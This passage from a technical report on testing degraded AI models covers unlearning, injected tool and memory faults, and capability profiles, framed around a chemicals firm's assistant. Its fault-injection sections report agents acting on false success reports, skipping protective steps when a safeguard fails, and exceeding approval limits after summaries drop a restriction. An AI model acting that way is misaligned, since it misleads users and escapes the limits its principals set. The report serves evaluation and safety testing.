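| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The fit stayed good for UNDIAL but fell sharply for gradient ascent on both models and for NPO on Llama. Picking the best of the three predictors after seeing the tenth domain gives better figures, such as 0.75 for Qwen under gradient ascent, but a user has to choose a predictor before seeing that domain. One extra domain is also too few to estimate how much the fit would vary across others.

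Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank risks, not to estimate exact damage. How well it ranks them is unclear because the paper gives conflicting results. For UNDIAL, the rank correlation is 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in the text, but 0.59 for Llama in a table, under what appears to be the same test.

A supplier could use such a predictor to compare several possible forget sets and reject the riskiest. The chemicals firm could not build one, because training it takes dozens of unlearning runs on the same model, and the firm does not have the forget set. The firm can still ask the supplier which topics the forget set covers and test the model most heavily on the topics closest to them.

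### Searching for knowledge holes

It is hard to tell from an average drop in score which questions a model now fails. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for individual failures. It counts a badly answered question as a knowledge hole only if the question is valid, the original model answered it well, and the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it. The last condition excludes knowledge that the developer meant to remove, but it also excludes any harmless knowledge in the forget set. RMU's forget set came from biology papers, and filtering for overlap and validity cut the RMU test questions from 1,000 to 105.

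In the keyword test, a language model picks words from the forget set and writes harmless questions that use them. For example, it might take the word "mix" from a text about mixing dangerous substances and ask about cooking. Ko and colleagues gave the questions to the model before and after unlearning, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

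Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to search for more failures. One model wrote new questions, starting from the keyword questions and similar questions based on the retain set, and the unlearned model answered them. The question-writing model earned ten points for a valid question that got a gibberish answer, fewer for one that got a better answer and none for an invalid question, with bonuses for variety. The researchers kept only the questions that had earned ten points, then removed any that were invalid, overlapped with the forget set or closely repeated another question.

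| Unlearning method | Very poor answers to keyword questions | Very poor answers to questions found by the search | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain set | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
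| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The 98.7% figure means that the model unlearned with RMU gave very poor answers to 74 of 75 questions. A rate near 100% was expected because each question had already produced a gibberish answer during the search, so the figure does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. It does prove that unlearning left gaps in the model's abilities, since the original model gave no very poor answers to the same questions and averaged 7.7 out of 10. Yet the score on the general benchmark barely changed after unlearning.

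The 75.2% figure is less affected by selection, because nobody chose the keyword questions for their failures. But those questions all use words from the forget set, and most of the firm's requests would not. To estimate how often the model would fail in use, the firm would need a random sample of its own requests.

It is also uncertain how far the holes extend. Ko and colleagues intended the search to reach topics unrelated to the forget set, but under RMU the questions it found were about as similar in meaning to one another as the keyword questions were. They suspect the search stayed largely in neighbouring subjects. The unlearned model failed, for instance, on a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

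Gibberish is easy to recognize as a failure, so many of these holes reduce residual competence without adding to the harmful failures counted in an operating envelope. A fluent recommendation to store ether in the wrong container might injure someone, yet score better than 1 with the judge. To adapt the search for an operating envelope, an evaluator would have to reward the question writer for eliciting harmful failures instead of gibberish.

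### Repairs that open new holes

The obvious way to repair an unlearned model is to train it on the questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried this on the model in the first row of the table, which had stopped giving harmful answers to requests from the forget set. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all the very poor answers to keyword questions, but the model then gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget-set requests. Training it to match the original model's predictions also fixed its answers to keyword questions, but raised harmful answers to 90%. A fresh search after each repair found new questions that got very poor answers 65.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.0% of the time after matching the original model's predictions.

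They also added the known holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, over three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero. Very poor answers to the keyword questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, then rose to 65.2% and fell to 27.6%, although the retain set contained 100 of those 161 questions in every round. New searches kept finding questions that the latest model failed. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that one version's holes will match the next's, even when the same developer made both with the same aim.

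*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in models that handle images as well as text. Its test questions share patterns of wording with the forget set, but not necessarily its subject. The researchers took patterns such as step-by-step instructions, or phrases like "fill A with B", from harmful answers and built harmless tasks around them. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU reduced average answer quality from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly, though a third fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

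A task can resemble the forget set in format as well as topic, and a list of topics would miss this. If a forget set consists mainly of instructions for making weapons, unlearning could also damage the assistant's instructions for cleaning up a spill, because both are numbered procedures. The firm should therefore test spill procedures even if its supplier confirms that the forget set never mentions spills.

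You and your colleagues also proposed a repair that protects such general patterns during unlearning. On LLaVA it worked almost perfectly, with answer quality at 7.07 and no successful harmful requests. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% before unlearning to 80%. Answer quality stayed near its original level, so this model would have passed a test that measured only useful answers. You and your colleagues suggest that the method wrongly treated the model's tendency to refuse as a general pattern and protected harmful content along with it.

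### Removed or only suppressed

A model may stop giving an answer because it no longer has the knowledge, or because training has taught it not to use the knowledge in certain situations. Barez and colleagues argue that fine-tuning methods typically mask abilities without eliminating them. Even if selected facts were completely removed, a model might rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge that remains.

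One sign of suppression is that forgetting depends on how the question is asked. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models forget 200 well-known people, one at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer in several question forms. The table gives the relative fall in that probability for Llama3-8B-Instruct, both for the target person and for knowledge the model should have kept.

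| Unlearning method | Target, plain question | Target, multiple choice | Retained knowledge, plain question | Retained knowledge, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1% | 5.7% | 48.1% | 5.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 20.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 19.6% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Refusal training used plain questions and had almost no effect on multiple-choice performance, so the model still had most of the knowledge. The training also reduced performance on plain questions about other people nearly as much as on those about the target. The model had apparently learned to decline a certain kind of question more than to forget a certain person. A multiple-choice benchmark would have missed both declines, and the model's scores on two of them barely changed while its score on a free-answer test fell. An evaluator who tests only multiple choice may therefore find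 that knowledge of the target survives but underestimate the collateral damage, while one who tests only plain questions may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Ye and colleagues propose redirecting the model's internal representation of the target to that of something else. In their example, a model asked about Stephen King answers with facts about Donald Trump. On Llama3, this lowered the probability of right answers by 71% in plain questions and 24.5% in multiple choice, more than any of the other methods, and did less damage to retained knowledge. Ye and colleagues count the natural-sounding answers as an advantage, but they could be a serious fault in a laboratory-safety assistant. If a developer redirected the representation of a toxic compound to that of a harmless one, the assistant might confidently give a technician the handling advice for the harmless compound, whereas a model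 trained to refuse would have sent them to the data sheet.

Asking a model questions in several forms can show that knowledge was suppressed but cannot prove that it was removed, because there are always more forms to try. Comparing the model's internals before and after unlearning, for instance by sparse model diffing, may provide further evidence, as a later section explains.

### Return after harmless training

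*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines which kinds of harmless data cause relearning when someone trains an unlearned model further. Training data that resembled the forgotten questions in form restored the answers, even though it concerned different people, while related material in another format did not. A firm that screens its fine-tuning data for dangerous topics could therefore still restore what its supplier removed. For example, the chemicals firm's old helpdesk replies might pass every such screen.

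A developer can try to make a model resist relearning, but a model that has become worse at learning anything would also pass a test of resistance. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off between resisting relearning and keeping the ability to learn new tasks, which it calls *plasticity*. It proposes a defence called Update-Matched Unlearning, which is meant to preserve plasticity.

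The defence rehearses later training on a copy of the unlearned model and records how the weights change. It then trains the model so that the target stays suppressed even after this update. To limit other damage, it also compares the model's predictions on retained text with those of an undefended reference. The choice of reference matters:

> before the update: (defended model + update) against (undefended model)
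>
> update-matched: (defended model + update) against (undefended model + same update)

If the reference model comes from before the update, any useful change from later training counts as damage, and the defence learns to reverse it. When both models receive the same update, those changes largely cancel out, and the comparison penalises only what the defence adds. Li and colleagues also give each candidate a short trial on a new task and release one that still learns well.

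They compared the versions by taking a small Llama model that had unlearned 40 questions about fictional authors and training it to classify news articles. The overlap in the table, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the wording of the forgotten answers the model reproduces.

| Version | Accuracy on news after training | Overlap with forgotten answers, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 82.0% | 19.3 → 22.2 |
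| Same, with the pre-update reference | 78.9% | 18.6 → 18.9 |
| Same, with Update-Matched Unlearning | 85.2% | 18.5 → 19.3 |

The version with the pre-update reference resisted relearning best and learned the news task worst. Update-Matched Unlearning resisted relearning slightly less than that version, but learned the news task better than the model without any defence. Before unlearning, the same Llama model reached 86.7% on the news task, so unlearning alone had lowered the score it could reach by nearly five points.

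Training on news brought back very few of the forgotten answers. The effect of later training looked larger on questions about real people. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on forgotten facts. Training it on 1,000 ordinary instructions raised the score to 33.3% at the worst settings that Li and colleagues tried. With their defence, it reached 9.9%. But these questions were multiple-choice, and a model with no knowledge would sometimes guess right. A score of zero suggests that the model had learned to avoid the right options, so some of the rise may be a return to guessing.

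The defence only partly protects a model that someone deliberately retrains on part of the forgotten material. For RMU on the fictional authors, such retraining raised the overlap on the remaining questions from 14 to 88. With the defence, the overlap after retraining was 52. Across three of the four unlearning methods, the defence lowered the score after retraining by an average of 28.8 points. With NPO, which already resisted relearning well, it lowered the score by only 3 to 4 points.

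NPO resisted relearning, but it also damaged knowledge that the model should have kept. In the Llama model's test about real people, accuracy on that knowledge fell from 89.2% to 56.3% under NPO and to 81.0% under gradient ascent. The defence raised the NPO figure only to 61.4%. All these experiments used models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether much larger models would show the same trade-off. The results still give the chemicals firm a reason to ask its supplier how useful a model remains as well as how well it resists relearning, because a model chosen for its resistance may answer ordinary questions badly or learn little from the firm's manuals.

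### Testing for presence and absence

An operating envelope for an unlearned model has to cover both the tasks the model should still perform and the knowledge it should no longer have. The definition can handle both if the evaluator treats requests for the removed knowledge as a separate task family. In that family, a correct and usable answer counts as a harmful failure, and a refusal counts as a success. The tolerable rate of harmful failures should be very low.

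| | Should still work | Should stay absent |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Which waste solvents must not share a drum | Knowledge useful for making chemical weapons |
| Harmful failure | Wrong advice that a technician follows | An answer that someone could use |
| Where to test most | Topics and forms of answer close to the forget set | Question forms that the unlearning did not use |
| Who can write the tests | A chemist at the firm | The supplier or a specialist laboratory |

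Evidence that a capability is absent is often weaker than it looks. Ko and colleagues stopped three of their unlearning methods once the model gave no harmful answers to the 50 examples in its forget set. These examples were the ones used for unlearning, so the model could behave worse on other requests. Even if they had been a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be about 6%. If the firm plans to fine-tune the model, someone also has to repeat the tests for absence on the fine-tuned version.

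Some knowledge belongs on both lists, such as which substances react to give a toxic gas. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may leave a model unable to recognise and avoid them. Whoever sets the tolerable rates has to decide before testing how much detail a warning about a toxic gas may contain. Otherwise, one evaluator could count the name of the gas as a correct answer and another as a leak.

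## Experiments that break part of an agent's tools or memory

Fine-tuning, compression and unlearning change a model's weights. An agent can also lose abilities while its weights stay the same, when a tool stops working or a line is deleted from its stored notes. This damage is easier to study because an engineer can cause it by fault injection and then reverse it.

### How fault injection works

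An agent system can include planners, several models, document search, long-term memory, connections to tools, and points where a person gives approval (Sharma and Shah, 2026, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*). For most fault tests, it is enough to distinguish the model, which chooses the next step, from the tools, the memory, and the harness that passes text between them.

The engineer runs a set of tasks with every part working, then repeats them with one part broken and compares the results. The healthy runs are necessary because agents often fail even when nothing is broken. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) analysed 142 failed runs from five benchmarks whose tools worked normally. Healthy runs also differ from one another. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), two runs of the same model on the same task left files, bookings and other records in the same state only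 63.3% of the time. So if an agent with a broken tool matches a healthy run 60% of the time, the fault may have had almost no effect.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this noise by recording every tool reply in a healthy run. It then replays the recording with one reply altered, and switches to the real tools only when the agent acts differently than it did in the recorded run. An engineer can then add a fix and repeat exactly the same fault.

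### When tools stay broken

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put a small program between agents and their tools. It could garble a few characters of a reply, replace much of its content, return the wrong type of data, send an error message, wait 30 seconds or never answer. The researchers based the mix of faults on problem reports in 1,774 public collections of tool software. About two-thirds of the mix was error messages that recurred on every call. People are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones, so the mix is a stress test and does not predict how often each fault occurs in real use.

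The study used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times without the testing program, three times with the program passing everything through unchanged, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in all. The pass-through runs checked that the program did not disturb the agents when no faults were present.

With faults, the average task score given by a judge model fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 93% of the runs with faults still ended with an answer, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

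Iannillo and colleagues sort the runs with faults into six outcomes, including no visible effect. Their labels are based on the task score, which does not measure harm.

| Outcome | Example from the study | Would the user see a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | A well-rated answer about upcoming conferences, given from memory after the tool failed | No, even if the dates are old |
| Partial degradation (56% of runs) | Fruit nutrition data, partly retrieved and partly remembered | Perhaps not |
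| Tool bypass (6%) | Unit conversions done from memory, without calling the converter | No |
| Graceful degradation | A message that the map search is unavailable, with an offer to try another way | Yes |
| Catastrophic completion | A polite statement that the agent cannot run the tools | Yes |
| Non-completion | Repeated calls to a tool that denies access, until the run hits its limit | Yes |

The map agent scored 0 although it did what an operator would want, and the "catastrophic" answer could hardly have harmed anyone. The conference answer scored 9.4, but a user might book travel based on outdated information.

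The faults were also not the main cause of tool bypass, which occurred in 27 of the 450 runs set up to have faults and in 21 of the 450 in which the program passed everything through. In 55 of the runs set up to have faults, none occurred, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those 55 runs, the score fell by 67% instead of 60%. An evaluator should therefore check the log to confirm that each fault took effect before counting the run as evidence that the agent can cope with it.

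The drop in score depended heavily on the task. Unit conversion kept 81% of its undamaged score, because the model could do the sums itself, while a task that needed live data about popular games kept only 3%. Agents generally kept much more of their score where the model's own knowledge could replace the tool than where only a specialised interface had the answer. The typical pure computation task kept 60%, while tasks with live data, developer tools or financial accounts typically kept 4 to 6%. Each group contained only two to four tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The paper describes long chains of steps as especially vulnerable, but its group of multi-step tasks kept 61%, the most of any group.

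The larger model was not more fault-tolerant. Under faults, it kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one and finished fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though about half of that gap existed without faults. The study tested only two models from one family and had a wide margin of error, so it cannot rule out a modest advantage for size. Still, the chemicals firm should not assume that a bigger model will handle a broken booking tool better.

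### Errors that look like normal replies

Kraishan had six models attempt 24 tasks, such as booking travel and handling support tickets, and broke tools along the way, in most cases for a single call. Kraishan recorded separately whether the agent noticed and whether it recovered. An agent counted as noticing if its next message treated the tool's reply as a problem.

| Fault | Agent noticed | Final state matched a healthy run |
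|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% (false alarms) | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed input field | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents responded to error messages far more reliably than to wrong content. Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state. The damage was much milder than in Iannillo and colleagues' study, probably because most of the faults in that study lasted for the whole run, so agents could not recover by retrying.

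The wrong values look harmless in the last column only because it measures the final state of the records. An agent that repeats a false stock level to the user changes no records, so the final state is correct even though the user is misinformed. Kraishan tried asking the agent to check each result in one pair of models, and it did not help. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts.

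The most dangerous fault for a booking tool is probably a false report of success. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it had not. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation every time before relying on the change and accepted the false report in 1 of 29 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and accepted the report in all 30 of its runs.

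In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to reread the reservation. Agents then relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76 of 115. Rereading helps but doesn't always prevent the error, since in 17 of the 101 runs the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation when it made its false claim.

### Finishing the task without its protection

Some tools exist to prevent harm, such as one that scans a file for private data before an upload or one that saves a copy of a document before an edit. If such a tool fails, the agent can often finish the job without it.

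In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on file changes, uploads and database queries that each required a protective step. In one experiment, the first three calls to the protection service failed, but the agent still had a permitted way to get equivalent protection. The researchers judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and queries rather than by the agent's account.

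| Result in 36 runs with a failing protection service | Qwen Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed with protection intact | 7 | 19 |
| Task completed without protection | 23 | 17 |
| Task not completed | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 100% on task completion and Qwen Plus scores 83%, but they score 53% and 19% when only protected completions count. The evaluator therefore needs both a completion rate and a safe completion rate for each task family. The difference between the two rates is the share of jobs that look successful but left out a safeguard.

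In an earlier experiment with seven models, agents lost protection in 33.5% of healthy runs, so the failing service was not the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protective step from the start in 25 of the 36 runs where the researchers had set the service to fail. Without healthy runs for comparison, an evaluator would blame the fault for behavior the agent already showed without it.

Telling agents about the failure did not reliably stop them from acting. In 68 runs, they went ahead after a trustworthy check had confirmed that the protection was missing. Ma and colleagues had more success with a gate, which is ordinary software that blocks the action until the protection is in place. They observed no loss of protection in 576 planned runs with a gate, as expected if the gate works. But gates also left tasks unfinished. With a gate that only blocked actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of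 35 tasks under faults. When the gate also listed the remaining permitted alternatives, the model completed 21 of 33.

### When memory loses a restriction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, the harness summarises it or keeps only a selection, a process that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context compaction. The agent then works from the shortened version, and a summary that describes the task well may leave out what the user forbade.

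Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave agents legitimate workplace tasks in a simulation, each with a limit on what the agent could do alone. A permitted way to do the task was always available. Partway through, the harness replaced the agent's history with a summary. On four kinds of task, agents crossed the limit in 87% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when the summary kept it, so shortening the history did no harm by itself.

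The 87% is higher than the overall rate because the four kinds of task were among those with the most violations. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, the rate was 62%. Even with the limit in view, agents in another set of tasks crossed it in 9% of the runs where they had an opportunity to.

Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, so their study does not measure how often summaries omit them by accident. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested accidental omission. An agent reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, with instructions not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing without permission before the harness shortened its history. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30% of sessions, or 13% if the user repeated the restriction.

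Estimates of how many restrictions survive vary widely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 17% in one test suite. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about 81% of users' requirements survived in 44 real coding sessions. However, instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but the files don't record that it must wait for approval. Because the estimates vary so much, the chemicals firm should measure how many restrictions survive in its own system.

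The usual way to keep restrictions from being lost in summaries is to copy them out of the history in a separate step and attach them unchanged to every later summary. This preserved most of them in the test suite with the 17% result. It will help less if the agent overlooks an instruction that is still there. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates lost instructions from overlooked ones by giving agents the same opportunity to break a rule when the rule is present, summarised, absent, or attached unchanged.

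Notes that an agent keeps between sessions can go wrong in similar ways. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. When facts changed, a memory that only added new entries did worse than no memory. An assistant that remembers a depot's old address could likewise do worse than one that looks it up each time.

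### A fault table for delivery bookings

The chemicals firm can put these results in a table for its booking tool. Suppose it runs 150 test bookings under each fault and tolerates harmful bookings at a rate of up to 2%. If none of the 150 bookings is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful rate is about 2%, so after even one harmful booking the firm must withdraw the task or change the conditions. The numbers below are invented.

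| Fault | Agent notices | What the agent does | Tasks withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error | 148 of 150 | Tells the user that nothing is booked, but claims a booking in 2 runs | All deliveries, until the tool works |
| The tool reports success but saves nothing | 31 of 150 | Tells the user in 119 runs that the drum is on its way | All deliveries, until a program rereads every booking |
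| The tool saves the booking, but its reply times out | 143 of 150 | Books a second delivery in 88 runs | All deliveries, until the tool rejects duplicates |
| The address lookup returns an old address | 12 of 150 | Sends the drum to the old site in 138 runs | Deliveries requested by site name |
| The check on whether a site may store the solvent is down | 150 of 150 | Books without the check in 40 runs | Deliveries of hazardous goods |
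| The summary drops "wait for my approval" | 0 of 150 | Books at once in 96 runs | Deliveries that need approval, until the tool itself requires it |

Kraishan's tests never leave a record half-changed, so they exclude the fault in the third row. Real software can save a booking and then fail to report it. The firm should also vary when each fault occurs. If the tool breaks after the assistant has cancelled an old delivery but before it has made the new one, stopping is not safe. Similarly, a minimal risk condition in driving can still be dangerous.

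The firm need not withdraw contract summaries because of a fault in the booking tool, since they do not use it. It still has to test each exception within deliveries separately. For example, before it keeps deliveries of office supplies running without the storage check, it has to confirm that the assistant can tell which goods are hazardous. That ability may have weakened when the supplier made the model unlearn some chemistry.

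The firm can withdraw a task during a fault only if something detects the fault. Ordinary software can recognise an error message and close the booking form. A false report of success triggers no alarm, so "the tool is telling the truth" cannot serve as a condition of use unless the firm adds a check. Without one, the faulty bookings belong to normal use and count towards the overall rate:

> overall rate of harm = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀,

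where p is the share of bookings affected by the fault, h₁ is the rate of harm with the fault and h₀ is the rate without it. If the tool falsely reports success once in 100 bookings, and the assistant passes on the false report in 119 of 150 such cases, the fault alone adds about 0.8 percentage points. The tests supply h₁ and h₀, but the firm can learn p only from records of the tool in service.

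He and colleagues' two models behaved in opposite ways under the same false report, so a new model version needs a new fault table.

### Faults that arrive together

Most of these experiments inject one fault at a time, while real outages often involve several. Iannillo and colleagues usually injected a single lasting fault per run, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect were brief or intermittent. Kraishan injected one fault per run.

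Longer tasks make combinations more likely. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each tool step its own chance of a fault. If that chance is q and the faults are independent, a task with k steps meets at least one with probability

> 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each step has an independent 10% chance of a fault, a five-step booking has a 41% chance of at least one fault and an 8% chance of two or more. Faults that share a cause coincide more often. For example, a network failure could disable the booking tool and the storage check at once.

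Repeating a single fault can change a test's result. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro went on to act without protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protection service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such rise, acting without protection in 13 runs after one failure and 11 after up to three, so an evaluator cannot apply the same correction to every model.

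One fault can also cause another. Suppose the booking tool is down for an hour and the assistant keeps trying. The error messages fill its history, so the harness summarizes the history and leaves out the instruction to wait for approval. When the tool recovers, the assistant books the delivery without approval. A test of the outage alone would end before the booking, and a test of the shortened memory alone would not show that an outage can cause the assistant to lose the instruction.

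Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. The six faults in the table form 15 pairs, which would take 2,250 runs at 150 per pair, and 20 groups of three. The firm can start with pairs that share a network, a login or a supplier, and with faults that lengthen the history. It can apply the same rule to untested combinations as to untested task families, and stop all bookings when it detects one.

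## Predicting residual competence from capability profiles and model internals

The chemicals firm cannot test every pair of faults, and there are even more ordinary tasks that staff might bring to the assistant. After a change to the model, the firm can test a sample of tasks and has to predict how the assistant will do on the rest.

An average score is a poor predictor of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model passes 80% of a test, the average implies an 80% chance on every question, from the easiest to the hardest. A better prediction needs estimates of what each question demands and how well the model can meet those demands. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a weaker system can be easier to deploy than a stronger one if its failures follow demands that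 people can identify, because the operator can then avoid giving it tasks with those demands.

### How ADeLe builds a profile

The most developed method is ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It produces a capability profile, a set of ability levels on named dimensions, in five steps:

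1. **Rubrics.** Written scales from 0 to 5 describe how much a question demands on each of 18 dimensions. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are broad fields of knowledge. The other two, how unusual a question is and how long it takes, cover things that make it harder without requiring more skill. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. **Annotation.** GPT-4o reads each question with each rubric and assigns a level. Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
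3. **Curves.** The model under test answers all the questions. For each dimension, software plots the share it passed at each demand level, leaving out questions that demand more on some other dimension. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape as demand rises.
4. **Ability levels.** The model's ability on a dimension is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. **Assessor.** A second statistical model learns from the results to predict whether the tested model will pass a question, using only the question's 19 numbers.

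On the knowledge scales, the levels run roughly from primary school to graduate study, and each step up is meant to cut the number of people who could answer to about a tenth. To check GPT-4o's annotations, five of the researchers rated 900 samples. Agreement between its ratings and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

An ability level is steadier than an average score because it depends less on the mix of questions. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B passed 62% of the questions used to fit its natural-science curve, which gave it an ability of 4.3. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would push its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. An evaluator who compares two versions of a model by ability level therefore avoids false alarms caused by a change in the mix of questions.

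Across the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, knowledge levels depended mostly on model size. They were lower in small models distilled from larger ones (trained on a larger model's outputs), but reasoning levels dropped much less in those models. A profile should reveal this kind of uneven loss in a damaged model, but Zhou and colleagues compared different models, none of which had undergone unlearning.

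### A worked example

Suppose the assistant has an ability of 4 in natural science and 3 in quantitative reasoning. A simple rule lets the scarcer ability decide. Let m be the smaller of the two margins (ability minus demand), and let

> chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5m)).

The 1.5 is an invented value that sets how steeply success falls. ADeLe's assessor works similarly but learns the relation from data instead of using a fixed rule. Suppose that unlearning lowers the natural-science ability from 4 to 3 and leaves quantitative reasoning unchanged.

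| Question | Science demand | Quantitative demand | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which two waste solvents must not share a drum? | 3 | 1 | 82% | 50% |
| How much absorbent does a 12-litre spill need? | 2 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| How should a technician dilute an acid in several steps? | 3 | 4 | 18% | 18% |

Before the change, the first question had margins of 1 and 2, so m was 1. After the change, m is 0. The other two questions were already limited by arithmetic, so losing some chemistry doesn't change their forecasts. The firm should therefore retest drum storage first.

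The example also shows that a model's ability level is well above the level of question it can safely be given. A model with an ability of 4 fails half of the questions at level 4. For a 98% chance of success under this rule, ability has to exceed demand by about 2.6 levels, so the undamaged assistant could be trusted only with questions that demand 1.4 or less in science and 0.4 or less in arithmetic. The limits are looser if some of its failures are harmless refusals. Either way, they depend on the top end of the curve, where a small error in shape makes a large difference to the number of failures.

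### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues scored their assessor by AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher forecast to a question the model passed than to one the model failed. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. They compared the assessor with a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a predictor that used embeddings of the same text.

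| Assessor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-level predictor did no better than the fine-tuned Llama, although it took four seconds to train on a laptop instead of 300 hours on a specialised chip. It did better on unfamiliar tasks, where an evaluator needs predictions, but its accuracy there varied by model. For GPT-4o the score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the training data and a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. That shortage will be worse for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

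Microsoft's blog post *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right, so the blog post's figure warrants caution until someone traces its source.

Calibration matters more than AUROC for an operating envelope. If an assessor is calibrated, a model passes about 90 of every 100 questions with a 90% forecast. The average gap between forecast and actual pass rates was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. These are good results, but if the firm tolerates harmful failures in 2% of cases, an average error of 4 points is twice the whole allowance. The firm can use forecasts to decide which tasks to test first, or which to suspend until it has tested them, but not to add an untested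 task family to the envelope.

ADeLe predicts whether a system will succeed at a task, but an operating envelope is meant to limit harm. An evaluator could train the assessor on harmful failures instead, but there may be few of them to learn from. If 1% of 16,000 answers are harmful, the assessor has 160 examples, spread over every subject. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the ADeLe paper, mentions a plan to extend the method from abilities to propensities, which describe what a system tends to do, such as whether it asks before it acts.

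### Ranking systems for real jobs

Unlike benchmark questions, job tasks such as keeping stock records accurate don't come with text that a model can annotate. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues, a mostly Cambridge-based group, tried to connect capability profiles with real work by asking employees what their jobs required.

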